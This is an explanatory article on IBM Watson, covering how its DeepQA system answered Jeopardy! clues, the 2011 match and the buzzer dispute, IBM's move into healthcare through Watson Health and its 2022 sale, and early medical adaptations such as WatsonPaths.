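# IBM Watson in healthcare: from the Jeopardy! win to the 2022 sale of Watson Health

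## What Watson was and why IBM took it into medicine

Watson was a computer system that IBM built to answer questions in ordinary English. In a match broadcast on American television in February 2011, it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful contestants in the history of the quiz show Jeopardy!. It finished with $77,147 against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter, as Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* reported at the time. IBM then spent about a decade trying to turn the system, and the name, into a medical business. It paid roughly four billion dollars for health-data companies, sold hospitals a product that ranked cancer treatments, and in 2022 sold most of its Watson Health unit, reportedly for just over one billion dollars.

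### Why IBM wanted a quiz

IBM wanted Watson to attract the kind of attention it had received for Deep Blue, the chess computer that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue brought the company enormous publicity but very little profit, because playing chess well did not carry over to problems that businesses would pay to solve. In *What Is I.B.M.’s Watson?*, a New York Times Magazine article, Thompson (2010) described executives in the mid-2000s looking for another contest that would attract the same attention but also meet a practical need. In *Building Watson*, a technical account by the system's builders, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) likewise wrote that IBM Research wanted a challenge that would rival the popular interest in Deep Blue and be clearly relevant to IBM's business. In a slide deck of the same title, Ferrucci (2010) listed the project's aims: scientific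 advances, usefulness to IBM's customers (health care already appears among their fields), and capturing the public imagination with "The Next Deep Blue".

Question-answering software seemed to fit the commercial half of the plan. Law firms search case law for precedents, and help desks search product manuals while customers wait on the phone, which adds to labour costs.

Accounts differ on who proposed Jeopardy!. According to IBM's company history page *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, the computer scientist David Ferrucci pitched the idea to his bosses in 2006. Ferrucci recalled in NASA's magazine ASK that senior executives had shopped the project around the company for several years and that only he was willing to take it on. Thompson's version is closer to Ferrucci's, with an executive suggesting the quiz and colleagues replying that it was too hard. If those two are right, IBM was looking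 for a public spectacle before it had a research plan. Ferrucci's group did a feasibility study at the end of 2006 and concluded that a winning system would take three to five years. In 2007 his managers gave him that time and a team of 15, which later grew to 25. IBM named the system after its first chief executive, Thomas J. Watson. The company would not confirm the cost, and outside estimates ran from $100 million to $1 billion, according to the magazine profile *IBM's Watson Is Learning Its Way To Saving Lives* (2012).

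### Why health care came first

IBM chose medicine well before it knew whether Watson could win *Jeopardy!* In its first public announcement, *IBM Developing Computing System to Challenge Humans on America's Favorite Quiz Show* (2009), the company promised only to help clients in many industries answer business questions. Late that year, a business development team began meeting outsiders to find out what the technology might be worth. John Kelly, the head of IBM Research, recalled in the 2012 profile that it seemed applicable almost anywhere. Executives chose medicine because success there would visibly benefit society and prove that the system could master a complex body of knowledge.

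By June 2010 Kelly was telling Thompson that he wanted to build "a Watson M.D., if you will". In January 2011 the Associated Press (2011) reported that IBM said winning the quiz was not the main prize, and that faster diagnosis was one of the real goals. IBM (2011) also named diagnosis as a use in its press release for the match. On 17 February, the day after the last episode aired, IBM (2011) announced a research agreement with Nuance, a speech-recognition company, with doctors at Columbia University and the University of Maryland as advisers. The two companies expected to have products on sale in 18 to 24 months.

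The case for using Watson in medicine was that most medical knowledge is text in journals, textbooks and doctors' notes, while business software was suited to numbers in fixed fields. Kelly also argued that new drugs and procedures were arriving faster than physicians could keep up with them. Herbert Chase, a Columbia professor who advised IBM, described testing the system with colleagues on the case of a pregnant patient with Lyme disease and a penicillin allergy. It proposed a drug that Chase thought was a mistake, but he then found that reviewers had declared it safe for such patients and that his own knowledge was about five years out of date.

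That story understandably impressed people, but it is one case, from an adviser to the project, and a favourable one because the right answer already existed in print. In Thompson's article, Stephen Wolfram, who had released a rival question-answering engine the year before, argued that Watson was not really answering questions. Thompson added that the system could handle only questions with an objectively knowable answer, and could not produce an answer that called for judgement. Choosing between cancer treatments often does call for judgement, so the objection applied directly to the market IBM had picked.

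The size of the health care market was probably another reason. IBM had annual revenue of about $100 billion, and Toni Sacconaghi, a financial analyst quoted in the 2012 profile, pointed out how hard it was for such a company to find new products big enough to matter. When IBM (2015) launched Watson Health, it put the world's spending on health care at $7 trillion.

### The terms, with an example of each

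Symbolic AI applies facts and rules that people have written down. Thompson illustrated it with Sherlock Holmes. If a programmer built a database linking Holmes to his hat, his violin and his catchphrases, a program could work out what sort of hat he wears. The same program could not answer a question about nuclear power, because nobody had entered anything on the subject. Medicine had such systems long before Watson. Internist-1, a program of the 1970s, encoded the expertise of a single physician, Jack Myers.

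Machine learning sets a program's behaviour by fitting a model to examples. A program given hundreds of articles about Sherlock Holmes can calculate that the words "deerstalker hat" tend to occur near "Professor Moriarty" and not near "Super Bowl", without anyone entering that link by hand. IEEE Spectrum's 2015 article *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* described how doctors and engineers trained the medical versions of Watson. They entered case studies and asked thousands of questions, and the program adjusted itself after mistakes, but researchers also altered the algorithms by hand.

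Question answering is the task of returning an answer rather than a list of documents, as a search engine does. For a practice clue about who received a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974, the top answer from IBM's quiz system was "Nixon". The system gave each answer a confidence, its estimate of the probability that the answer was right. IBM called the underlying software architecture DeepQA.

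Clinical decision support is software that advises a doctor about a particular patient. In 2012 Mark Kris, a lung-cancer specialist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer hospital, demonstrated an early version of what became Watson for Oncology. He entered test results for an invented patient, Ms. Yamato. The program gave him three courses of chemotherapy to choose from, one with a confidence above 90 percent and two above 80 percent. When Kris added that she was coughing up blood, it removed one drug from the top-ranked course.

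A tumour board, which some hospitals call a multidisciplinary team, is a meeting of cancer specialists who agree on a treatment for each patient. For a woman with early breast cancer, a surgeon, a pathologist, a radiotherapist and a medical oncologist might discuss whether to give chemotherapy before or after surgery. Researchers compared Watson's advice with the decisions of these boards.

An electronic health record is the hospital's digital file on a patient. A blood-pressure reading goes into its own field, where any program can find it, while a nurse's remark that the patient has seemed more tired since the last treatment goes in as free text. The Week's *Watson* quoted a doctor who needed 20 minutes to an hour or more to read one record, which explains the appeal of a machine that could do the reading. But the records also made Watson hard to build. IEEE Spectrum found that they were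 often full of errors and that hospitals had designed them more for administration than for care.

### Chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2007 | IBM commits to the Jeopardy! project under David Ferrucci. |
| 14 January 2011 | Watson defeats Jennings and Rutter at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. The recording airs on 14, 15 and 16 February. |
| 17 February 2011 | IBM and Nuance announce their medical research agreement, with Columbia and Maryland as the first medical partners. |
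| 2012–2013 | Memorial Sloan Kettering, the Cleveland Clinic and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas work with IBM on medical versions of Watson. |
| February 2013 | IBM, Memorial Sloan Kettering and the health insurer WellPoint introduce the first commercial products based on Watson. |
| 13 April 2015 | IBM forms Watson Health and agrees to buy two health-data companies, Explorys and Phytel. |
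| February 2016 | IBM announces the purchase of a larger one, Truven Health Analytics. |
| Early 2017 | News breaks that MD Anderson has stopped its Watson project after spending $62 million. |
| 2017–2018 | Critical press reports question Watson's results, especially in cancer care. |
| 21 January 2022 | IBM announces an agreement to sell Watson Health assets to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm. |
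| 30 June 2022 | The sale closes, and the new owner launches the business as Merative. |

### One name, many products

Most products that carried the Watson name after 2011 differed from the quiz system. Even for the 2012 medical version, IBM had changed the software and algorithms, and the hardware had shrunk from about a dozen server racks to the size of a double-door refrigerator. In 2014 IBM put $1 billion into a new Watson Group. In 2015, after buying AlchemyAPI, it launched Watson-branded programming interfaces that let outside developers call IBM's software from their own (Datanami, 2019). By autumn 2016 there were more than three dozen of these interfaces, according to a Fortune interview with the manager of the Watson business.

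The Watson name also covered very different things within health care. The partners IBM listed at the launch of Watson Health included a wellness app, a question-and-answer tool for dermatologists and an on-screen "Nurse Sophie" who checked on elderly people at home. Explorys, one of the two companies IBM was buying, had grown out of the Cleveland Clinic in 2009 and held data on 50 million patients. Outside health care, IBM opened a Munich headquarters for "Watson Internet of Things" in December 2015, and other Watson products forecast the weather or measured water use from satellite images.

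MIT Technology Review's *Don't Blame Watson for IBM's Slide* (2016) repeated a Financial Times complaint that IBM had grouped so many technologies under the brand that it was hard to tell what Watson was. Eric Brown, IBM's research director for Watson, told IEEE Spectrum that it was a collection of technologies that the company combined differently for each use. IBM later narrowed its use of the name, which, according to its *This Is Watson*, now appears only on products that make significant use of Watson technology. The name is still used in "watsonx", the brand of the AI behind the Wimbledon tennis app that IBM announced in June 2026 (IBM, 2026).

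Evidence about one Watson therefore need not hold for another. According to IBM's company history, roughly 70 percent of the world's finance institutions use Watson, but that is not evidence of the quality of its cancer treatment recommendations. Likewise, a hospital that found poor advice in Watson for Oncology had not shown that DeepQA was bad at answering quiz clues. The price paid for Truven's databases in 2022 doesn't measure the quality of either system.

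### Two questions

In 2021 The New York Times called Watson a sobering example of technological hype and hubris in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* Darrow (2017) had already raised the possibility of hype in *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?* Hype explains the gap between what IBM promised and what it delivered, but not why it delivered so little. The fault could lie in the software, the way IBM adapted it to medicine, the data hospitals could supply, or the business IBM built around it. A popular explanation is that Watson used symbolic AI, a superseded technique. If that were true, its failure would give little reason to worry about the machine-learning systems that hospitals use today.

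IBM's losses do not prove that AI products in healthcare cannot be profitable. IBM's return on the data companies it bought and resold is separate from a hospital's return on software that advises its doctors. IBM made both hard to check while the business was running. Darrow reported that IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, declined to publish Watson's revenue or profit, saying that a young business needed protection. IBM is still cited as a failure in the field. In September 2026, Fortune ran a commentary by the chief executive of Zocdoc, a service for booking doctors' appointments, that named IBM and Walmart among the companies that had tried to disrupt health care and failed.

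## How Watson answered Jeopardy! questions

For each clue, Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored each one in dozens of ways, and combined the scores using weights learned from old clues. It buzzed in only when its confidence in the best answer was high enough.

### What the game demanded

A game of Jeopardy! has two rounds of 30 clues, in six categories of five, and a final clue. The host reads a clue aloud, then a light comes on, and the first of the three players to press a button may answer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and gives the other two a chance. Players phrase their answers as questions ("What is Chicago?"), a formality that is easy to program.

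On a few clues, a player has to answer. Three in each game, the Daily Doubles, are hidden on the board, and only the player who uncovers one may answer it. That player bets some of their winnings before seeing the clue. In the last round, Final Jeopardy, everyone bets and writes down an answer. Ferrucci and colleagues estimated that a computer would need to answer about 70 percent of the clues, get more than 80 percent of those right, and take three seconds or less each time.

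IBM used those two percentages to measure the system throughout the project. Percent answered is the share of clues the system attempts, and precision is the share of attempted clues it gets right. The system attempts a clue only when its confidence is above a threshold, so raising the threshold lowers percent answered and, if the confidence estimates are reliable, raises precision.

Ferrucci and colleagues explained why this matters with two imaginary systems that are both 40 percent accurate, meaning that each would get 40 clues in 100 right if it had to answer all of them. One has perfect confidence estimates, so it ranks the 40 clues it will get right above the 60 it will get wrong. If it attempts only its top 50, it gets 40 right, a precision of 80 percent. The other system's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, so it gets about 20 right out of any 50 it attempts, and its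 precision stays at 40 percent. If all the clues were worth the same, the first system would finish 30 clues' worth of money ahead and the second about 10 clues' worth in debt.

To set a human standard, IBM analysed nearly 2,000 past games. The winners had typically answered between 40 and 50 percent of the clues, with a precision between 85 and 95 percent. In a 2011 talk summarised by the Computing Community Consortium (2011), Ferrucci put the averages at 47 and 90 percent. Jennings answered 62 percent with 92 percent precision over the 74 games he won in a row in 2004. These figures aren't quite comparable with Watson's, because a contestant answers only the clues on which he beats two rivals to the button, while IBM's laboratory tests let Watson attempt any clue.

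### Where IBM started

IBM already had a question-answering system called PIQUANT, which four people had been developing for six years. It ranked among the top few entrants in the Text Retrieval Conference, a regular evaluation of such systems, and got about a third of the questions right. Those questions were much plainer than Jeopardy! clues, and entrants had a week to answer 500 of them.

The team spent four weeks adapting PIQUANT and tried it on 500 clues picked at random from 15 years of the show. It answered 13 percent of them correctly. On the 5 percent of clues where it was most confident, it was right 47 percent of the time. OpenEphyra, an open-source system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, also scored below 15 percent. IBM did little tuning on either system, so both could have scored higher, but they fell so far short that tuning seemed unlikely to be enough.

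Two simpler experiments showed that IBM needed to combine the coverage of text search with the reliability of database lookup. One system ran the clue through a text search engine and proposed the titles of the documents it found as answers. The other looked up the people and places named in the clue in a database and proposed whatever the database linked to them. Text search got more clues right overall, but its confidence scores were nearly useless. Database lookup had much better confidence scores when it found a match, but it found few matches.

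The team then spent months programming methods from the research literature into a conventional system, but made little progress. In the last quarter of 2007 it adopted DeepQA. Ferrucci said the new design assumed that no single algorithm would solve the problem. Researchers would write many competing algorithms, and the software would learn from examples how to combine them. By 2010 DeepQA used more than 100 techniques for analysing language, finding candidate answers and weighing evidence.

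### From clue to candidate answers

Every use of DeepQA, including in medicine, begins with gathering content. For the quiz, IBM loaded encyclopedias, dictionaries, thesauri, news articles and literary works. Software then expanded this collection automatically. For each starting document, it retrieved related pages from the web, cut them into self-contained passages, scored how informative each passage was about the original subject, and kept the best ones. IBM also added structured sources such as DBpedia, a database of facts, and WordNet, a database of relationships between English words. Watson was not connected to the web while it played.

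Watson first analysed the clue's wording. It parsed the grammar, picked out names, and looked for the word that indicates what kind of thing the answer is, which IBM called the lexical answer type. In a clue about a maneuver invented in the 1500s to speed up a game, the type is "maneuver" and the answer is castling. In a random sample of 20,000 clues, IBM's team found 2,500 different types, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues. About 12 percent of clues had no explicit type. This is why IBM didn't build a specialised database for each subject. Watson could answer fewer than 2 percent of clues just by looking the answer up in an existing database.

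DeepQA had to split some clues into parts. One asked for the most northerly of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations, an answer no document was likely to state directly. DeepQA could first find the four countries (Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea) and then determine which was farthest north. It used both hand-written grammatical rules and statistical classifiers to decide when and how to split a clue.

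Watson then searched for as many plausible answers as possible, even though many would be wrong. It used several text search engines to find whole documents and short passages, and it also queried its databases. From the results it extracted short candidate answers, such as the title of an encyclopedia article or a name in a passage, and typically ended up with several hundred. For about 85 percent of questions, the right answer was among the top 250.

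That figure was also the upper limit on Watson's accuracy, because no later step could add a right answer that was missing from the candidates. At this stage the team therefore preferred a long list of candidates, even if many were wrong.

Scoring every candidate answer thoroughly would have taken too long, so DeepQA first ran a few quick tests and combined the results into a single score. One test estimated how likely the candidate was to be the right type of thing. IBM called this step soft filtering. Roughly 100 candidates passed. The rest skipped the detailed analysis but stayed on the list for the final ranking.

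### Scoring the evidence

For each candidate that passed the filter, Watson searched again, this time requiring the candidate to appear in the results. More than 50 separate programs, which IBM called scorers, then rated how well the retrieved passages supported the candidate.

Watson's builders give the example of the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", whose answer is Nixon. One passage Watson retrieved, "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974", names both men, so Ford is also a candidate answer. Three of the scorers handled the passage as follows.

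One method counted the words that the clue and the passage had in common, giving more credit to rarer words. Another found the longest stretch that the clue and passage shared, here the date, using an algorithm from biology for comparing molecular sequences. Neither could separate the two men, because both names are in the same passage, which matches the clue equally well whichever name is being tested.

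The third scorer compared logical forms. A logical form is a diagram of a sentence in which the points are words and the lines between them are grammatical or semantic relations. The answer to the clue is the person who received the pardon. In the passage, Ford pardons Nixon, so this scorer rated Nixon well above Ford.

Scoring by word overlap is quick and works on almost any text, but it doesn't capture who did what to whom. Scoring by logical form does, provided the software has parsed both sentences correctly, and it often misparses clues full of jokes. DeepQA used both kinds of scorer, and its final stage determined how much weight to give each.

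Other scorers checked dates, places and the reliability of the source. For a clue about a man who took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes. Thoreau was born in 1817, so the date check ruled him out. For a clue asking which country shares Chile's longest land border, plain search ranked Bolivia first, because their border dispute had often been in the news. Argentina scored better on geography, supporting passages and source reliability, and Watson correctly chose it.

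### Merging, ranking and confidence

At this point a single question could have hundreds of candidate answers and perhaps hundreds of thousands of scores. DeepQA first merged candidates that were the same answer in different words. Otherwise, "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe" might have split the evidence between them, and either could have lost to a worse answer.

It then turned the scores into a ranking and a confidence. An explanation from the American Statistical Association describes this as a weighted sum. Each score is multiplied by a weight, the results are added up, and the candidate with the highest total wins. A logistic function then converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

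confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)), where total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are the scores for one candidate and the w's are the weights. A total of 0 gives a confidence of 50 percent, a total of 2 gives about 88 percent, and a total of −2 gives about 12 percent.

IBM trained the weights on old clues with known answers, so that right answers tended to score high and wrong ones low. *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, by Gondek, Lally and colleagues, describes a training set of about 25,000 Jeopardy! questions. These produced 5.7 million pairs of a question and a candidate answer, or roughly 230 candidates per question, and each pair had 550 features.

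Watson did not compute just one sum. It applied this kind of model several times in succession, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence* explains. It also had separate models for broad classes of question, which helped because evidence that settles a factual clue may be useless for a rhyming puzzle. At every step, people wrote the scorers and the data determined how much each one counted.

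Watson's confidence in an answer was based on past Jeopardy! clues. A confidence of 80 percent meant that about 80 percent of answers with similar scores on those clues had been right.

### Four years of small gains

By the end of 2008, DeepQA could attempt 70 percent of the clues in a test set of 12,000 that the team had not used for development and answer about 70 percent of those attempted correctly. By the time Ferrucci and colleagues published their account in 2010, it was answering about 85 percent correctly at the same attempt rate, which put it within the range of past winners.

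A core team of about 20 researchers and engineers did most of this, working in one shared room instead of offices. In three years they ran more than 5,500 experiments, averaging about 2,000 hours of processor time each. Every two weeks they rebuilt and tested the whole system. According to the project slides by Ferrucci and colleagues, the team added a new component to the next build only if it had improved on the last build's results. Many clever methods failed this test because a component that worked well alone might add nothing when combined with the others.

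Some of Watson's early mistakes were absurd. One clue, in a category of New York Times headlines, described something that came to an end in 1918 and deserved an exclamation point. An early version answered "a sentence". The correct answer was World War I, and the team then improved how the software weighed dates. One researcher sorted the test clues by year and found that Watson did worse on those written after 2002, when the show's writers had started making clues more playful. Progress slowed towards the end because the remaining errors were either very hard to fix or too specialised for a fix to help much elsewhere.

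Clues that depended on something they didn't mention were another persistent difficulty. One read, "On hearing of the discovery of George Mallory's body ..." To answer "Edmund Hillary", the software had to identify Mount Everest, which isn't in the clue.

A single processor needed about two hours to answer a question, but the game allows about three seconds. Processors can score different candidate answers at the same time, so the work is easy to divide. Two hours of work split perfectly among 2,500 processor cores would take just under three seconds, and IBM got the time down to between three and five seconds. The machine that played in 2011 had 2,880 cores.

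### Learning when to bet

Winning also depended on strategy, and a second group at IBM worked on how much to bet, which square to choose, and when to risk an answer late in the game. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) describes a simulator of the game, built from records of about 3,000 past episodes, in which Watson's strategies played millions of games. The simulator ignored the content of the clues and modelled only how often each kind of player buzzes, how often they are right, and how they bet.

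The simulator predicted Watson's results closely. Between October 2009 and March 2010, Watson played 73 practice games against former contestants of ordinary ability and won 64 percent. Before a second series, against players who had reached the semi-finals or final of the show's annual Tournament of Champions, the simulator predicted that Watson would win 72 percent of its games. Watson won 39 of the 55, or 71 percent.

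The simulator also estimated how much strategy helped Watson. With the same ability to answer questions, the simulated Watson won 50 percent of its games using simple rules of thumb for betting and choosing squares, and 70 percent using the advanced methods. Much of the improvement came from Daily Doubles, since Watson calculated where they were likely to be and was better than human players at deciding how much to bet on them.

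### The 2011 match

IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out clues with pictures, sound or video because Watson couldn't see or hear. Gondek (2010), in *How Watson “sees,” “hears,” and “speaks” to play Jeopardy!*, noted that the show makes the same concession to blind and deaf contestants. IBM and the producers also left out categories that need a spoken explanation from the host, such as one in which the clue "Vain" stands for the postal codes of Virginia and Indiana.

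The match consisted of two games, with the totals added together. The scores below come from Markoff's *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’* (2011) and HPCwire's *Watson Goes Undefeated in Three Night Jeopardy Series* (2011).

| Point in the match | Watson | Jennings | Rutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game one, after the first round | $5,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Game one, final score | $35,734 | $4,800 | $10,400 |
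| Game two, after the first round | $4,800 | $8,600 | $2,400 |
| Total over both games | $77,147 | $24,000 | $21,600 |

Watson won the first prize of $1 million, which IBM gave to two charities, World Vision and World Community Grid. Jennings received $300,000 and Rutter $200,000. Each said he would donate half, according to CBS News.

The second game was closer than it looks from the total. Jennings led by $15,000 to $6,273 at one point in the second round. He recalled in Slate working out that the last Daily Double had to be under one of two clues in the same category. He chose the $1,200 clue, but it wasn't there. Watson then took control of the board and found it under the $1,600 clue. IBM's researchers acknowledged to Markoff that if Jennings had found it, the match might have come down to Final Jeopardy.

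Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the first game. The clue, in the category U.S. Cities, asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named for a battle. The answer is Chicago. Watson answered Toronto, followed by five question marks to show its low confidence. Ferrucci explained to Markoff that in past games the answers in categories with such titles had often been countries, people or European cities. The system had therefore learned to treat the title as weak evidence rather than a rule.

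The mistake cost Watson only $947, the amount it had bet. Its confidence was similarly low on a Daily Double about a 1959 book in the second game. It answered "Dorothy Parker" with 14 percent confidence, eWeek reported, and had 10 percent confidence in the correct answer, *The Elements of Style*. Watson would not have buzzed in with confidence this low on an ordinary clue, but the rules required it to answer both times.

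### The dispute over the buzzer

Many viewers thought Watson had won because of its reflexes. A former champion called the match an unfair fight in Discover's *Jeopardy Champion*. Jennings wrote that in games between humans, the player who is fastest on the buzzer wins more often than the player who thinks fastest, and that a machine only magnifies this. In a radio interview after the broadcast, he and Ferrucci agreed that Watson had been quicker than its opponents, according to KUNC's *Who Is the New Overlord* (2011).

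Gondek had argued in IBM's defence before the match that Watson had to press a real button with a mechanical thumb. Watson received the text of the clue when it appeared on the board and an electronic signal when the light came on, and it could only react to that signal. Good human players listen to the host and time their press for the end of the last word, so they can sometimes get in faster than Watson's best reaction.

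Anticipating the signal to buzz is risky because a player who presses too early is locked out, for half a second according to Ferrucci and colleagues or about a quarter of a second according to Markoff. Watson never had to take that risk, because when it was very confident it could press within 10 milliseconds of the signal. In one round it was first on 24 of the 30 clues. Three equally quick players who all wanted to answer would each be first a third of the time. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that in this situation Watson was first about 80 percent of the time against average contestants and about 70 percent of the time against players as good as Jennings and Rutter.

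This probably mattered a great deal, judging by the same researchers' figures. They estimated from the records of the ten best players in their data that such a player tries to answer about 86 percent of the clues and gets about 92 percent of those right. Watson's published level was 70 percent attempted and 85 percent of those right. Watson had improved somewhat by the time of the match, and the human figures are only estimates, but Jennings and Rutter probably still knew more of the answers. Watson probably won because it knew nearly as many, was quicker to the button, and bet better.

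To be first on 24 of 30 clues, Watson also needed 24 answers it was confident enough to give, and it had to find them while the host was still reading. Both human players told Markoff that Watson's speed was not necessarily an unfair advantage.

### What two games can show

The match showed that a computer could answer difficult questions on almost any subject fast enough to compete, and could estimate when it was likely to be wrong well enough to be useful. No earlier system had come close to doing this.

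The match was a poor measure of Watson's accuracy, though, and its builders had said beforehand that a small number of games would not be statistically meaningful. Two games contain at most 122 clues. If a system attempted 84 of them with a true precision of 85 percent, chance alone could easily put its observed precision anywhere from about 77 to 93 percent, a range that includes both Watson's laboratory result and Jennings's 92 percent. The dollar totals are even less informative, because a few large bets can decide them. Watson had also lost 16 of 55 practice games against champions, so a defeat in January 2011 would have been unlucky but not very surprising.

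Watson's results on thousands of clues it had not seen before, and in more than 100 practice games, are better evidence of its ability than the televised match. They support the claim that Watson was very good at Jeopardy!, and systems like PIQUANT performed far worse. But Watson's performance depended on tens of thousands of old clues with settled answers, from which it learned which evidence pointed to a correct answer.

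## From quiz clues to patient cases

Jeopardy! suited DeepQA because every clue had one accepted answer, which some document usually stated outright. Questions about patients often have neither property. IBM's researchers first retrained the quiz system on medical trivia, then built WatsonPaths on top of it to work through whole cases.

### What changes when the question is a patient

In one exam question, a 32-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes has worsening kidney failure. Her haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, is low, but her red blood cells look normal. The answer is a shortage of erythropoietin, a hormone that prompts the body to make red blood cells. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) uses this case to show why finding the right passage is not enough. A solver has to know four facts, which may be in four different documents: low haemoglobin indicates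 anaemia, anaemia with normal red cells is a distinct type, the kidneys produce erythropoietin, and a lack of erythropoietin causes this type of anaemia.

Diagnosis also requires weighing the findings together. *Clinical Decision Support*, an IBM slide deck (Kohn, 2012), works through the case of a 58-year-old woman with fever, thirst, a dry mouth, dizziness, poor appetite, frequent urination and trouble swallowing. A urinary tract infection directly explains the fever, poor appetite and frequent urination. It might indirectly explain the thirst and dry mouth, because fever can cause both, but it does not explain the trouble swallowing. As Kohn added the patient's medical history and medicines, the leading diagnosis moved from influenza to urinary infection to diabetes, and then to diabetes together with oesophagitis, an inflammation of the gullet that her osteoporosis drug can cause. A laboratory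 culture confirmed that she also had the urinary infection, so the best answer was a combination of conditions. The example illustrated how IBM wanted the software to reason, but it did not test the software.

Several answers can also be acceptable at once. For a patient with a red, painful eye, blurred vision and sensitivity to light, Kohn's slides showed confidences of 91 percent for uveitis, 48 percent for iritis and 29 percent for keratitis. These add up to 168 percent, which is possible because the answers can overlap. Iritis is a form of uveitis, so a doctor could accept either.

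This makes marking the software's answers much harder. *AdaptWatson* (Ferrucci and Brown, 2012), an account of IBM's method for moving Watson to a new field, required experts to review the output of each test run, because the software might find correct answers that the writer of the answer key had not considered. A quiz show employs people to settle such disputes in advance, but in medicine IBM had to pay specialists to do it, and some decisions had no reference answers. IEEE Spectrum reported that when IBM modelled the choices of lung-cancer specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, the team had to learn the right answers by watching doctors practise, because no journal article or guideline yet contained them.

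### Retraining the quiz system

*Watson: Beyond Jeopardy!* (Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues, 2013) described the software IBM wanted to build, which would consider many possible diagnoses, show the evidence for each, and identify missing information to ask the doctor for. IBM's team began with material much closer to the quiz, using 5,000 questions from Doctor's Dilemma, the American College of Physicians' trivia competition for doctors in training. One asks which gene's mutations cause familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited bowel disease (the APC gene). Another lists joint pain, abdominal pain, a raised purple rash and signs of kidney inflammation, and asks for the name of the syndrome (Henoch-Schönlein purpura).

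A doctor who helped train the system described three kinds of adaptation in slides published by NIST, the US standards institute. Content adaptation meant giving the software medical sources, including the Merck Manual, the College's textbook and study guide, journals and clinical guidelines. The team had to balance reliability against recency, since the newest research is often the least settled. They also used the Unified Medical Language System, a large public dictionary of medical terms, to label the concepts in these texts.

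Training adaptation meant refitting the weights to medical questions with known answers, because weights that suited a quiz show might not suit medicine. Siegel, a radiologist at the Baltimore veterans' hospital who worked with IBM, listed popularity among the kinds of evidence that the quiz system scored. Favoring well-known answers may help with trivia, but it could make the system less likely to suggest a rare disease.

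Functional adaptation meant writing new software to analyse questions, propose answers and score evidence, though some quiz components could be reused. Kohn suggested that the programs that reasoned about geography could be reworked for the human body, to follow a pain that starts in the fingertips and moves up the arm. He also suggested that the programs for dates could handle the order in which symptoms appear. Matching patients' everyday words to medical terms needed new algorithms.

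The team measured the retrained system's precision on 188 Doctor's Dilemma questions it had not seen, a small test by the standards of the quiz project. Brown, Epstein and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* that test sets of a few thousand clues could usually distinguish versions of the system that differed by half a percentage point. The quiz team needed that sensitivity because removing any one of the 50 evidence scorers never changed accuracy by as much as one point, although all 50 together raised it from 50.0 to 71.1 percent. With 188 questions and an accuracy near 50 percent, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so a test this size would have missed most of the small gains that had built up the quiz system. Ferrucci and Brown wrote more generally that without enough data it was very hard, if not impossible, to develop general algorithms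 for a new field.

Doctor's Dilemma was still a quiz, with questions that have a single best answer and usually describe a disease, not a person. The NIST slides compared that stage to a medical student's book learning, which alone can produce a hypochondriac. The plan was to follow this stage with 130 case discussions from the New England Journal of Medicine, a simulation of human physiology developed at the University of Maryland, and finally patients' records.

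### How WatsonPaths worked through a case

Before designing WatsonPaths, the researchers asked medical experts to explain how they solved exam cases. Many drew a diagram with the patient's symptoms at one end, the likely causes in the middle and a conclusion at the other. WatsonPaths built a similar diagram automatically and used the medical version of Watson to fill in the links.

Lally and colleagues gave the example of a 63-year-old man who has had a resting tremor for two years. It began in his left hand and now affects the whole arm. His face is expressionless and he has difficulty walking. The question is which part of his nervous system is most likely affected. The answer is the substantia nigra, a small region deep in the brain. To answer correctly, one has to recognise Parkinson's disease, which the question doesn't mention.

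To extract the findings from a patient case, the software parsed each sentence and looked up its terms in a medical dictionary. Hand-written rules then handled negation, so that "no cough" did not count as a cough, and converted laboratory values into findings, so that a haemoglobin of 9 became "low haemoglobin". Because errors in these steps would have compounded, the researchers also trained statistical models on cases in which medical students had marked the findings and their qualifiers, such as when a pain started.

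On unseen cases, these models found 65 percent of the items they should have marked (recall), and 71 percent of the items they did mark were correct (precision). If the students had marked 100 items, the models would have found 65 of them and added about 27 that were wrong.

This matters when findings have to be combined. Suppose a diagnosis depends on four findings, and the software detects each one independently with a probability of 65 percent. It would then detect all four in 0.65⁴, or about 18 percent, of cases. This is an illustration, not a measured result. Misses probably cluster in badly worded cases, which would make complete sets more common, and the recall figure also covers the links between findings and their qualifiers. WatsonPaths also ran questions about whole sentences, so it could sometimes use a finding it had failed to extract. Even so, a missed finding could remove the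 one fact that ruled out a wrong diagnosis.

WatsonPaths then decided which findings to pursue, since symptoms are usually more useful starting points than normal test results or a patient's age. It used a small map of medicine, which the team called the Emerald, that listed relationships such as diseases producing findings and treatments treating diseases. With this map, WatsonPaths could turn the man's symptoms into a subquestion about which disease causes them. Watson's answers included Parkinson's disease, Huntington's disease and diseases of the cerebellum.

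It also worked backwards from the exam's answer options. For the substantia nigra, it generated a question about which disease was most likely to affect that region, and the answers again included Parkinson's disease.

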